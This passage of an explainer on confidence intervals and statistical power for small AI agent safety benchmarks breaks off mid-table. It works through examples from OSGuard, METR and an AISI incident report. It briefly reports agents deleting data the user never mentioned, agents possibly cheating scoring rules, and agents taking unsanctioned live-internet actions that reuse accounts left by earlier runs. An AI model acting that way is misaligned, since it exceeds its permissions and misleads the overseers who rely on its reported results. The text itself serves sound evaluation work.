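# Statistical power and confidence intervals for small AI agent benchmarks

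## What a benchmark score estimates and why twenty tasks say little

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools. It reads files, runs commands or clicks through web pages, and uses the result to choose its next step. An agent benchmark measures how well an agent does on a fixed set of tasks, called the *task suite*. Each *task* has a starting environment (such as a folder of code or a virtual desktop), an instruction, and a rule for scoring the outcome. A *run* is one attempt by the agent at one task. A judge, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores each run.

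Two numbers matter for safety work. The pass rate is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. The unsafe-action rate is the share of runs with at least one action that breaks a stated safety rule. An agent can complete the task and break a safety rule in the same run. In one task from *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, the agent is asked to clear the YouTube entries from a browser's history, which also contains planted entries that it should leave alone. An agent that wipes the whole history does what the user asked but also destroys data the user never mentioned.

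Suppose a team has a coding agent and 20 hand-written tasks. It runs the agent once on each task. It then adds a confirmation rule, which requires the agent to ask a person before any command that deletes data or changes permissions, and reruns the agent once on each of the same 20 tasks.

| | Without the confirmation rule | With the confirmation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs | 6 of 20 (30%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
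| Passed runs | 14 of 20 (70%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

The safety gain, meaning the fall in the unsafe-action rate, is 20 percentage points. The rule also seems to lower the pass rate by 5 points, or one task. The team would like to announce that its rule removes two thirds of unsafe behaviour with almost no loss in task success. To support that claim, it needs to know how much these four percentages would change if it had written 20 different tasks or run the same ones again.

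### The tasks stand for a larger population

The team cares about how well the coding agent will do the jobs that users bring, and the 20 tasks stand in for those jobs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, made this idea precise for language-model evaluations. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The evaluator wants the average score over that population, and the test score is an estimate of it. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, calls the population a "question universe". Miller wrote mainly about question-and-answer tests, but the argument applies to any task that yields a score.

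Miller splits the score on question $i$ into two parts, $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$. Here $x_i$ is the average that the model would reach on that question over endlessly many attempts, and $\epsilon_i$ is what luck adds or takes away in this one attempt. For a test of $n$ independent questions, the variance of the average score is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ measures how much the questions differ from one another and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ how much the outcome on a single question changes between attempts. So a score varies with the tasks drawn and with the run.

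Agents' results vary a lot, both between tasks and between runs of the same task. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists random sampling of the model's output, the hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure as causes of variation between runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that tests agents mainly on software tasks, gives an example of both kinds of variation. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

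The population view assumes that tasks are drawn at random, which they rarely are. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used random sampling, alone or with other methods. Another 12.3% took their items only from datasets that were conveniently available. The invented team didn't sample either. It wrote down 20 tasks that came to mind, so its population is something like "the tasks this team would have written had it gone on writing". The team can use statistics to estimate how well the 20 tasks represent that population, but it has to use its own judgement about how well that population represents the users' work.

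Changing the population of tasks can change the headline result. METR estimates a "time horizon" for each agent, which is the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and the estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it updated the pool without rigid selection criteria.

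The one exception to the population view is when the 20 tasks are the entire job, as with an acceptance checklist for a tool that does exactly those 20 things. The tasks would then not be a sample, and the only uncertainty would come from variation between runs. Safety claims are almost never limited to a fixed list of tasks, since a claim such as "the confirmation rule makes the agent safer" is about tasks that nobody has written yet.

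### The standard error of a proportion

How far a measured rate tends to stray from the true one follows from a short calculation. Score a run 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is not. Let $p$ be the true unsafe-action rate, that is, the chance that a fresh task from the population, run once, ends in an unsafe action. The average of the score is $p$. A run that scores 1 lies $1-p$ away from this average, which happens with probability $p$. A run that scores 0 lies $p$ away, which happens with probability $1-p$. The variance is the average squared distance:

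$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

For independent runs on $n$ independent tasks the variances add, so the number of unsafe runs has variance $np(1-p)$. The measured rate is that number divided by $n$, and dividing a quantity by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$. What remains is $p(1-p)/n$, and its square root is the standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This is roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true rate, $p$. Evaluators don't know $p$, so they use the measured rate in its place.

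With one run per task, the formula already covers the luck in both which tasks were chosen and how each attempt went. In one of Miller's worked cases, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Differences between questions then contribute a variance of 1/12, and differences between attempts at the same question contribute 1/6. The sum is 1/4, which equals $p(1-p)$ for an average success rate of one half. Running each task several times reduces only the part that comes from the attempts, so evaluators need more tasks to reduce the rest.

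Standard error of a measured rate, in percentage points, with one run per task:

| Tasks | True rate 30% | True rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| 200 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The error is inversely proportional to the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. Going from 50 tasks to 200, for example, cuts the error from 6.5 points to 3.2. Cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many tasks, such as 2,000 instead of 20. Doubling a suite from 20 tasks to 40 reduces the error by only about 30%.

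In the invented example, the unsafe-action rate without the confirmation rule is 30%, with a standard error of about 10 points. Suppose the true rate is 30% and many teams correctly test the same agent, each drawing its own 20 tasks. Only about 19% of the teams would count exactly six unsafe runs. About one in nine would count three or fewer and report a rate of 15% or less, and about one in nine would count nine or more and report at least 45%. The pass rates are no more precise. The drop from 14 passes to 13 is 5 points, and each pass rate has a standard error of more than 10 points.

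In the 5% column, the error of 4.9 points is about as large as the rate itself, so it is less reassuring than it looks. If the true rate of unsafe runs is 5%, about 36% of 20-task suites would show no unsafe runs, and their owners might conclude that the agent is safe. This is a particular problem for safety evaluation, where people hope to reach low rates.

The formula is also valid only if the tasks are independent. Ten variants of one task that differ only in file names carry less information than ten separate tasks, which matters a good deal for program-generated suites.

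### Intervals, tests and power

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that contains the true rate in 95% of repeated evaluations. The simplest formula, which Miller gives, is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The 95% describes the method, and an evaluator cannot tell whether any single interval contains the true rate. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo criticizes AI companies for mostly drawing error bars of one standard error on each side. Such bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time, though readers treat them as nearly certain to do so. Arawjo also warns that the 1.96 formula works poorly below about 30 observations. Other intervals are more accurate at that size.

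When comparing two rates, the *null hypothesis* is the assumption that nothing changed. For the invented team, it is that the confirmation rule does not change the unsafe-action rate in the population. Even if that is true, two evaluations would seldom produce the same count, so a difference alone does not show that the rule had an effect. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. A small p-value means that the data would be surprising if nothing had changed. People often misread the p-value as the probability that nothing changed.

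Analysts usually set a threshold of 5% in advance and call a difference statistically significant when its p-value falls below it. A *false positive* is a significant result for a change that has no effect, and the threshold is meant to limit these to about one in twenty tests of such changes. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists, and the usual target is 80%. The same design can have excellent power for a drop from 60% to 10% and almost none for a drop from 12% to 10%. Anthropic's post points out that a test with few questions can detect only large differences. A non-significant result on a small suite is therefore weak evidence that a safety change failed.

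### How small agent suites are

Published suites are often not much bigger than twenty tasks. *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compares earlier benchmarks for agents that manage computer networks and cloud services, two of which have 33 and 48 tasks. The part of OSGuard in which agents carry out whole tasks has 45, which Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan made by adding hazards to 40 tasks from OSWorld, an older desktop benchmark. METR's suite is larger, with 228 tasks, but only the long tasks are informative about the most capable agents, and just 31 would take a person eight hours or more.

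| Suite | Tasks | Standard error at a true rate of 30% (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoCopilot (network management) | 33 | 8.0 | Zhou and colleagues |
| AIOpsLab (running cloud services) | 48 | 6.6 | Zhou and colleagues |
| OSGuard, tasks with added hazards | 45 | 6.8 | Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan |
| METR, tasks of 8 hours or more | 31 of 228 | 8.2 | METR |

The standard errors in the table come from the formula above, for one run per task and independent tasks.

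These benchmarks are small mainly because they take expert labour to build. In network operations, specialists write both the problems and the correct answers by hand, and Zhou and colleagues report that recent efforts produced fewer than 300 queries after months of work. They have an interest in saying so, because their own benchmark, NetArena, generates its tasks automatically, but the way OSGuard was built makes their claim believable. For every task, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan had to modify the environment so that an unsafe shortcut looked natural, keep a safe path open, and write checks on file contents, permissions, settings and the like. They also used only tasks that the agent could already complete in their original form, so that a failure would reflect a safety problem and not a lack of skill. This restriction left them with fewer tasks.

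METR also pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks so that it knows how long each one takes a person. A single attempt at an eight-hour task takes a full working day. METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relies on estimates for the other 26.

Running the agent also takes work. METR launches six runs per task, around 1,000 for one model. In theory this takes about a day, but in practice it takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to review runs in which the agent may have cheated the scoring rule. A larger suite adds to this work for every model tested.

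When METR increased its number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper end of the 95% interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. (Those figures predate a correction that METR made to its calculations in March 2026.) Newer models have since exceeded what the larger suite can measure reliably. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR marks anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

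The OSGuard results show how a small suite weakens a safety claim. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested a guardrail, a second model that reviews each action before the agent carries it out. On 45 tasks, the agent completed the task unsafely in 17 runs (37.8%) without the guardrail and 15 (33.3%) with it. Each rate has a standard error of about 7 points, and a difference of two runs is too small to establish even the small, targeted improvement that Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan describe.

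### How often benchmark papers test their results

An often-repeated statistic in this debate is that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used proper statistics, but the wording varies by source. Arawjo writes that 16% "conducted any statistical tests". The press release, Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), reports that 16% used "statistical methods when comparing model performance". A later survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), refers to "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests".

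All three go back to Bean and colleagues, and the survey's version is correct. According to the review's results section, 16.0% of papers (about 71) used uncertainty estimates *or* statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues shorten this to "any statistical testing" in their recommendations, which is probably where the looser versions come from. A paper that gave error bars but tested nothing could count towards the 16%, so the share that ran a significance test is at most 16% and presumably lower. The standard for counting was also low, since the reviewers gave "mean and variance" as one example of an answer to their question about statistical methods.

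The 16% figure rests on a fairly careful search. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The published agreement scores do not cover the question about statistics, so the 16% could be off by some points, but hardly by enough to make the practice common.

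That figure covers language-model benchmarks in general, not agent suites specifically. It also excludes anything AI companies released without peer review, and it stops at 2024. *EvalSafetyGap* rightly cautions that a reported difference can be real even if nobody tested its significance. A 15-point gap is safe to trust without a test on a benchmark with thousands of independent questions, but it may well be luck on one with 30 or 50 tasks. Omitting the test therefore does the most harm in small suites, which agent research tends to produce.

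Reporting of uncertainty has improved since then, but unevenly. Arawjo has recently seen more error bars from AI developers, though nearly all are standard errors and many are unlabeled, and found only METR plotting 95% intervals. OSGuard, by Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, gives 95% intervals for its other test, in which guardrail models classify 324 single actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. It gives only percentages for the 45 full tasks, where the uncertainty is larger.

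## Confidence intervals for pass rates and unsafe-action rates

The simplest 95% interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is inaccurate for the invented team's better result. With the confirmation rule, the coding agent was unsafe in 2 of 20 runs. That is 10%, with a standard error of 6.7 points, so the formula gives a range from −3.1% to 23.1%, which includes impossible negative rates. The upper end is also too low, so cutting the range off at zero would not be enough. Standard statistical software includes better formulas, which need only the same two counts.

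### Four formulas

Let $k$ be the number of unsafe runs (or passed runs), $n$ the number of tasks, each run once, $\hat p = k/n$ the measured rate, and $z = 1.96$. All four formulas assume that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance $p$ of being unsafe.

The *normal* interval, also called the Wald interval, is the familiar one:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

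The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. It also uses the measured rate in place of the true rate to compute the standard error, which causes most of its problems on small suites. A team that happens to see few unsafe runs gets a low rate and, because $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ shrinks with it, a small standard error too, so the luckiest results get the narrowest error bars. With no unsafe runs, the interval has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), who argue against using this interval on small benchmarks, note that it also extends below zero whenever $\hat p$ is positive but less than $1/(1+n/z^2)$. For 20 tasks at 95% confidence, that threshold is 16.1%, so this happens with one, two or three unsafe runs.

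The *Wilson* interval keeps the bell curve but computes the standard error from each candidate true rate. It contains every $p$ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the measured rate:

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

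For 2 of 20, the interval runs from 2.8% to 30.1%. The upper end is easy to check. If the true rate were 30.1%, the standard error would be 10.3 points, and the measured 10% would be 20.1 points, or 1.96 standard errors, below the true rate. The interval is centred on 16.4% rather than the measured 10%, and it can never go below 0% or above 100%.

The *Clopper-Pearson* interval does without the bell curve and uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the rate at which a count of $k$ or fewer would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which $k$ or more would:

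$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_{\text{up}}^{\,i}(1-p_{\text{up}})^{n-i}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_{\text{low}}^{\,i}(1-p_{\text{low}})^{n-i}=0.025$$

The lower end is 0 when $k=0$, and the upper end is 1 when $k=n$. For 2 of 20, the interval is 1.2% to 31.7%. This method has at least 95% coverage, meaning its intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Coverage is usually higher because counts are whole numbers and the probabilities can't add up to exactly 95%. The extra coverage makes the interval wider.

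The *Beta-posterior* interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each rate was before the evaluation. The usual choice treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After $k$ unsafe runs out of $n$, the updated distribution is

$$p \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\; 1+n-k)$$

and the middle 95% of it is the interval, 3.0% to 30.4% for 2 of 20. Bayesians call this a credible interval, and its meaning is the one that people often wrongly give to a confidence interval: if the prior is acceptable, the true rate lies in this range with a probability of 95%. The same distribution answers other questions. The team could work out, for instance, that its agent still has about an 18% chance of a true unsafe-action rate above 20%.

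95% intervals for the unsafe-action rate on 20 tasks:

| Method | 6 unsafe | 2 unsafe | 0 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (Wald) | 9.9% to 50.1% | −3.1% to 23.1% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 14.5% to 51.9% | 2.8% to 30.1% | 0% to 16.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 11.9% to 54.3% | 1.2% to 31.7% | 0% to 16.8% |
| Beta posterior | 14.6% to 52.2% | 3.0% to 30.4% | 0.1% to 16.1% |

The Wilson and Beta-posterior intervals are nearly identical, although the first is frequentist and the second is Bayesian. The same methods apply to pass rates. The team's 14 passes out of 20 give a Wilson interval of 48% to 85%, and its 13 passes with the confirmation rule give 43% to 82%. On OSGuard's 45 full tasks, the Wilson interval for the rate of unsafe completions is 25% to 52% without the guardrail and 21% to 48% with it.

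The confirmation rule may have made a detectable difference even though the team's two unsafe-action intervals, 15% to 52% and 3% to 30%, overlap. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, so a difference can be significant even when the intervals overlap slightly. To compare the two agents, the team needs a confidence interval for the difference between their unsafe-action rates.

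### How often each interval contains the true rate

With 20 tasks, only 21 counts are possible (0 through 20), so coverage can be computed exactly. Coverage at a given true rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the counts whose intervals contain that rate.

Coverage of nominal 95% intervals on 20 tasks:

| Method | True rate 30% | True rate 10% | True rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (Wald) | 94.7% | 87.6% | 63.9% |
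| Wilson | 97.5% | 95.7% | 92.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.5% | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Beta posterior | 97.5% | 95.7% | 92.5% |

The normal interval works well when the true unsafe-action rate is 30% but badly when it is 5%, the sort of rate a safety team hopes to reach. Almost all of the misses at 5% come from the 36% of suites with no unsafe run, where the interval has zero width and so excludes the true rate.

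The Wilson interval's coverage can also fall too low. On 20 tasks with a true unsafe-action rate just under 0.9%, coverage drops to about 84%, because a single unsafe run produces an interval that starts above the true rate and so overstates the danger. An upper end below the true rate would be worse for a safety claim, but on 20 tasks this cannot happen when the true rate is below 16.1%, because the upper end is 16.1% even with no unsafe runs.

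Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage using 100 true rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 sets. They computed intervals for every set at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how many contained the true rate. They repeated the experiment five times with new random numbers.

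On 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Coverage falls to about 87% for 30 questions, 77% for 10 and 50% for 3, according to an exact calculation with true rates spread evenly, as in the experiment. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals' coverage stayed close to 95% at all four sizes.

The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian interval, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that its prior assumes. When they drew rates from narrower distributions instead, such as ones concentrated around 17% or 83%, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small sets, though less so as the sets grew. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so its good results don't depend on a prior matching the true rates.

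The *bootstrap*, another popular method, did about as badly as the normal interval. It draws many new sets of 20 results at random from the 20 observed, allowing repeats, and uses the spread of their averages to estimate the uncertainty. If no observed run was unsafe, no redrawn run can be unsafe, so the interval again has zero width.

The same faults occur on real benchmarks. In a tool-use test from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, the agent must spell out given strings using 26 tools, each of which types one letter. Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for several language models on the test's 20 questions. Some of the normal intervals extended beyond 0% or 100%, and others had zero width. The same happened on 15 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Coverage can't be measured in either case because nobody knows the models' true rates.

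Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval for a single rate and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested interval methods on simulated data and on small random subsets of real benchmark results. For a single pass/fail rate on 15 to 100 items, Arawjo also recommends Wilson and advises strongly against the bootstrap. The accompanying software, evalstats, prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and the invented team's suite has only five tasks more than that minimum.

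### Where the normal interval is good enough

Miller's guide to error bars, by contrast, advises evaluators to compute standard errors from the central limit theorem and build intervals from them. This advice is for evaluations with "a large number of questions", and the guide's examples range from 164 coding problems to 9,622 reading questions. Bowyer and colleagues put their limit at "a few hundred" in their paper's title, but they don't give an exact number because it depends on the case.

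The comparison below shows why. It gives both intervals for a measured rate of 30% and for one of 2%.

| Tasks | 30%, normal | 30%, Wilson | 2%, normal | 2%, Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.0% to 39.0% | 21.9% to 39.6% | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 500 | 26.0% to 34.0% | 26.1% to 34.2% | 0.8% to 3.2% | 1.1% to 3.6% |
| 2,000 | 28.0% to 32.0% | 28.0% to 32.0% | 1.4% to 2.6% | 1.5% to 2.7% |

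At a rate of 30%, the two methods agree to within a percentage point on 100 tasks, so the choice between them hardly matters. At 2%, the upper ends of their intervals on 100 tasks are 4.7% and 7.0%, so the choice could decide whether an agent meets a 5% safety limit. On 500 tasks, the upper ends still differ noticeably relative to the 2% rate. The number of unsafe runs matters more than the number of tasks, and a 2% rate on 100 tasks gives only two unsafe runs. Miller's formula is therefore reliable for pass rates far from 0% and 100% with about a hundred tasks or more, but low unsafe-action rates may need a thousand or more.

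An evaluator with yes/no outcomes can use the Wilson interval for a suite of any size, since it takes no extra work and gives the same answer as Miller's approach on large suites. Miller's general standard error also handles partial credit, whereas the Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta-posterior formulas work only for outcomes of 0 or 1. Miller extends it to grouped questions, which need wider intervals than any of these four formulas provide.

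### When no run is unsafe

Suppose the confirmation rule had worked even better, and the team had seen no unsafe actions in 20 runs. The measured rate would be 0%, but a low but nonzero true rate could easily produce the same result. The useful figure is the highest true rate that is still plausible given the data.

If each run is unsafe with probability $p$, it is safe with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent runs are all safe with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

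$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 runs, the upper bound is 13.9%, so the team could not rule out that its agent still acts unsafely in about one run out of seven, nearly half the 30% rate it measured without the rule.

Taking logarithms of both sides of the equation gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. This shortcut is called the *rule of three*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Doctors faced the same problem when a small drug trial showed no side effects.

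| Runs, none unsafe | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

These bounds are one-sided. The lower end is zero, so the whole 5% of allowed error is on the upper side. The Clopper-Pearson interval in the earlier table is two-sided and allows only 2.5% error on the upper side, so its upper end for 0 of 20 is 16.8% rather than 13.9%. Either type of bound is acceptable if the evaluator chooses it in advance and reports the choice.

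To bring the bound below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 runs with no unsafe actions. One unsafe run among the 299 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, so a team that wants to show a rate under 1% should plan for more runs.

### How much evidence a clean result gives

In a paper on *red-teaming* (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), Kaur uses the same formula to calculate how often a model with a fixed true rate $p$ would produce a clean result by luck, rather than to find which rates are compatible with a clean result. The paper calls this the false-certification probability, $(1-p)^n$.

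| True unsafe-action rate | 20 runs | 250 runs | 520 runs | 2,100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% |

Kaur's paper is a preprint, but its table is easy to check with a calculator, and the values above for 250, 520 and 2,100 runs agree with it. The column for 520 runs corresponds to AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. An agent that misbehaves in 1% of runs would almost never complete 520 independent runs without misbehaving, but one that misbehaves in 0.1% of runs would do so more often than not. On the invented team's 20 tasks, even the agent with the 1% rate would show no misbehavior about four times out of five.

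The name "false certification" invites a misunderstanding. The 59.4% is the chance of a clean result *if* the rate is 0.1%. The chance that an agent with a clean result has that rate is a different number, and it depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand. Kaur deals with this through the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the same result is under two hypotheses. Let the worrying hypothesis be an unsafe-action rate of $p$, and let the acceptable one be half of that. For a clean result on $n$ runs the ratio is

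$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the prior odds of the worrying hypothesis by $\Lambda_0$ gives the new odds. A ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. For small $p$, the logarithm of the ratio is about $-np/2$, so with a fixed number of runs the ratio approaches 1 as the harm gets rarer.

For an evaluator who at first considers both hypotheses equally likely, a clean result lowers the probability of the worrying one from 50% to the following values:

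| Worrying rate against acceptable rate | After 20 clean runs | After 520 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% against 5% | 25% | under 1% |
| 1% against 0.5% | 47% | 7% |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | 50% | 44% |
| 0.01% against 0.005% | 50% | 49% |

Seeing no unsafe runs is informative only when the evaluator had reason to expect some. At a rate of 1%, 520 runs should produce about five unsafe ones, so seeing none is surprising. At 0.01%, they should produce 0.05 on average, so seeing none is expected. Shifting the odds by a factor of ten takes 458 clean runs when the worrying rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%.

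Kaur's conclusion doesn't depend on setting the hypotheses only a factor of two apart. The easiest possible comparison is between the worrying rate and an agent that is never unsafe. The likelihood ratio is then $(1-p)^n$, which is also the false-certification probability. For a worrying rate of 0.1% and 520 clean runs, it is 0.59, which lowers a 50% probability that the agent has the worrying rate to 37%, so the evidence is still weak.

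Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed harm. When the possible harm rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one harm in 520 runs multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by only 1.30. A single harm is therefore stronger evidence than a clean result when harm is rare. Kaur adds that the order reverses at 1%, where a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of one harm. This figure is correct but easy to misread, because both results are then evidence for the lower rate, as the higher rate would produce about five harms in 520 runs.

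An evaluator can strengthen a clean result by adding runs or by using a test that better separates bad models from acceptable ones. Kaur's ratio depends on how often the test provokes the unsafe behaviour in each kind of model. For example, if a test provokes it in 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt divides the odds that the model is bad by nine. If the test succeeded equally often against both, a failed attempt would leave those odds unchanged, however high the success rate. Agent tasks with a tempting unsafe shortcut, like those in OSGuard, apply this idea. These tasks produce more unsafe runs for the same effort, but the resulting rate describes situations with a planted hazard, not the agent's everyday work.

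These intervals require a correct count of independent trials. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has carried out one trial in Kaur's sense, and counting it as a hundred would make a failed attack look far more reassuring than it is. The unit of counting also matters when harm does occur. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur discusses, reports a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts, for which the exact interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. This interval applies to prompts, not responses. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't compute the rate per response.

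### Runs or actions: the AISI count

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 122 runs with seven models and 19 such actions, which occurred in 10 of the runs, so the count depends on whether the unit is the action or the run.

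Unsafe actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, a rate of 8.2% with a Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%. The rate counts runs rather than actions because the formulas need an outcome of 0 or 1 for each trial, and one run can contain many unsafe actions. Dividing the total of 19 unsafe actions by 122 runs gives 15.6%, with an interval of 10.2% to 23.0%, but this calculation is invalid. With enough unsafe actions per run, the result would exceed 100%.

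Actions in the same run are also far from independent, since an agent that starts on a forbidden plan will often take several steps to carry it out. AISI states that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents". The number of actions cannot serve as the numerator of a proportion, but it helps describe how far a run went, and an evaluator can report the average number per run with a suitable method.

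Pooling the models hides most of what happened:

| Model | Runs | Unsafe runs | Measured rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

AISI attributes two of the actions to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 produced nine of the ten unsafe runs. The pooled rate of 8.2% describes neither model. It also depends on how AISI divided its runs among the models, since Mythos 5 accounts for 35% of them. If all seven models had received equal numbers of runs and shown the same individual rates, the pooled rate would have been 3.4%, which is below the lower end of the pooled interval. The interval accounts only for random variation with this particular mix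 of models.

The clean record of the five other models is weak evidence about any one of them. They had fewer than nine runs each on average, and nine clean runs leave a one-sided upper bound of 28%. A model with a true rate of 20.9%, the figure measured for Mythos 5, would have nine clean runs about 12% of the time, so one of the five could have a rate that high. It is unlikely that most of them do, since three such models with nine runs each would all stay clean only about 0.2% of the time.

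Even the intervals for single models are probably too narrow. AISI found that some agents discovered and reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left online, so one unsafe run could make the next more likely. The 122 runs also used only two test environments, one existing and one new. They can show how often these models misbehaved in those environments, but even many more runs there would reveal little about how the rate varies from one task to another.

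## Running each task several times

The hypothetical team would find it far easier to run its agent ten times on each of its 20 tasks than to write 180 new ones. Both plans give 200 runs, but the repeats would barely improve the estimate of the unsafe-action rate, while the new tasks would cut its standard error to less than a third of its current value.

### Variance between tasks and within them

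Each task $i$ has its own true rate $x_i$, the share of runs that would be unsafe if the agent attempted that task endlessly. Let $B$ be the variance of these rates between tasks. Let $W$ be the variance between runs of the same task, $x_i(1-x_i)$, averaged over all tasks. These are the two parts of Miller's formula under shorter names. If an evaluator runs each of $n$ tasks $k$ times, the variance of the average is

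$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nk}$$

From here on, $k$ is the number of runs per task, no longer the number of unsafe runs. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding runs per task shrinks only the second.

For yes/no outcomes, $B$ and $W$ add up to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 at the team's rate of 30%. Suppose $B = 0.14$ and $W = 0.07$. An agent would have this split if it was always safe on 14 of every 25 tasks, always unsafe on 4, and unsafe half the time on the other 7.

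| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
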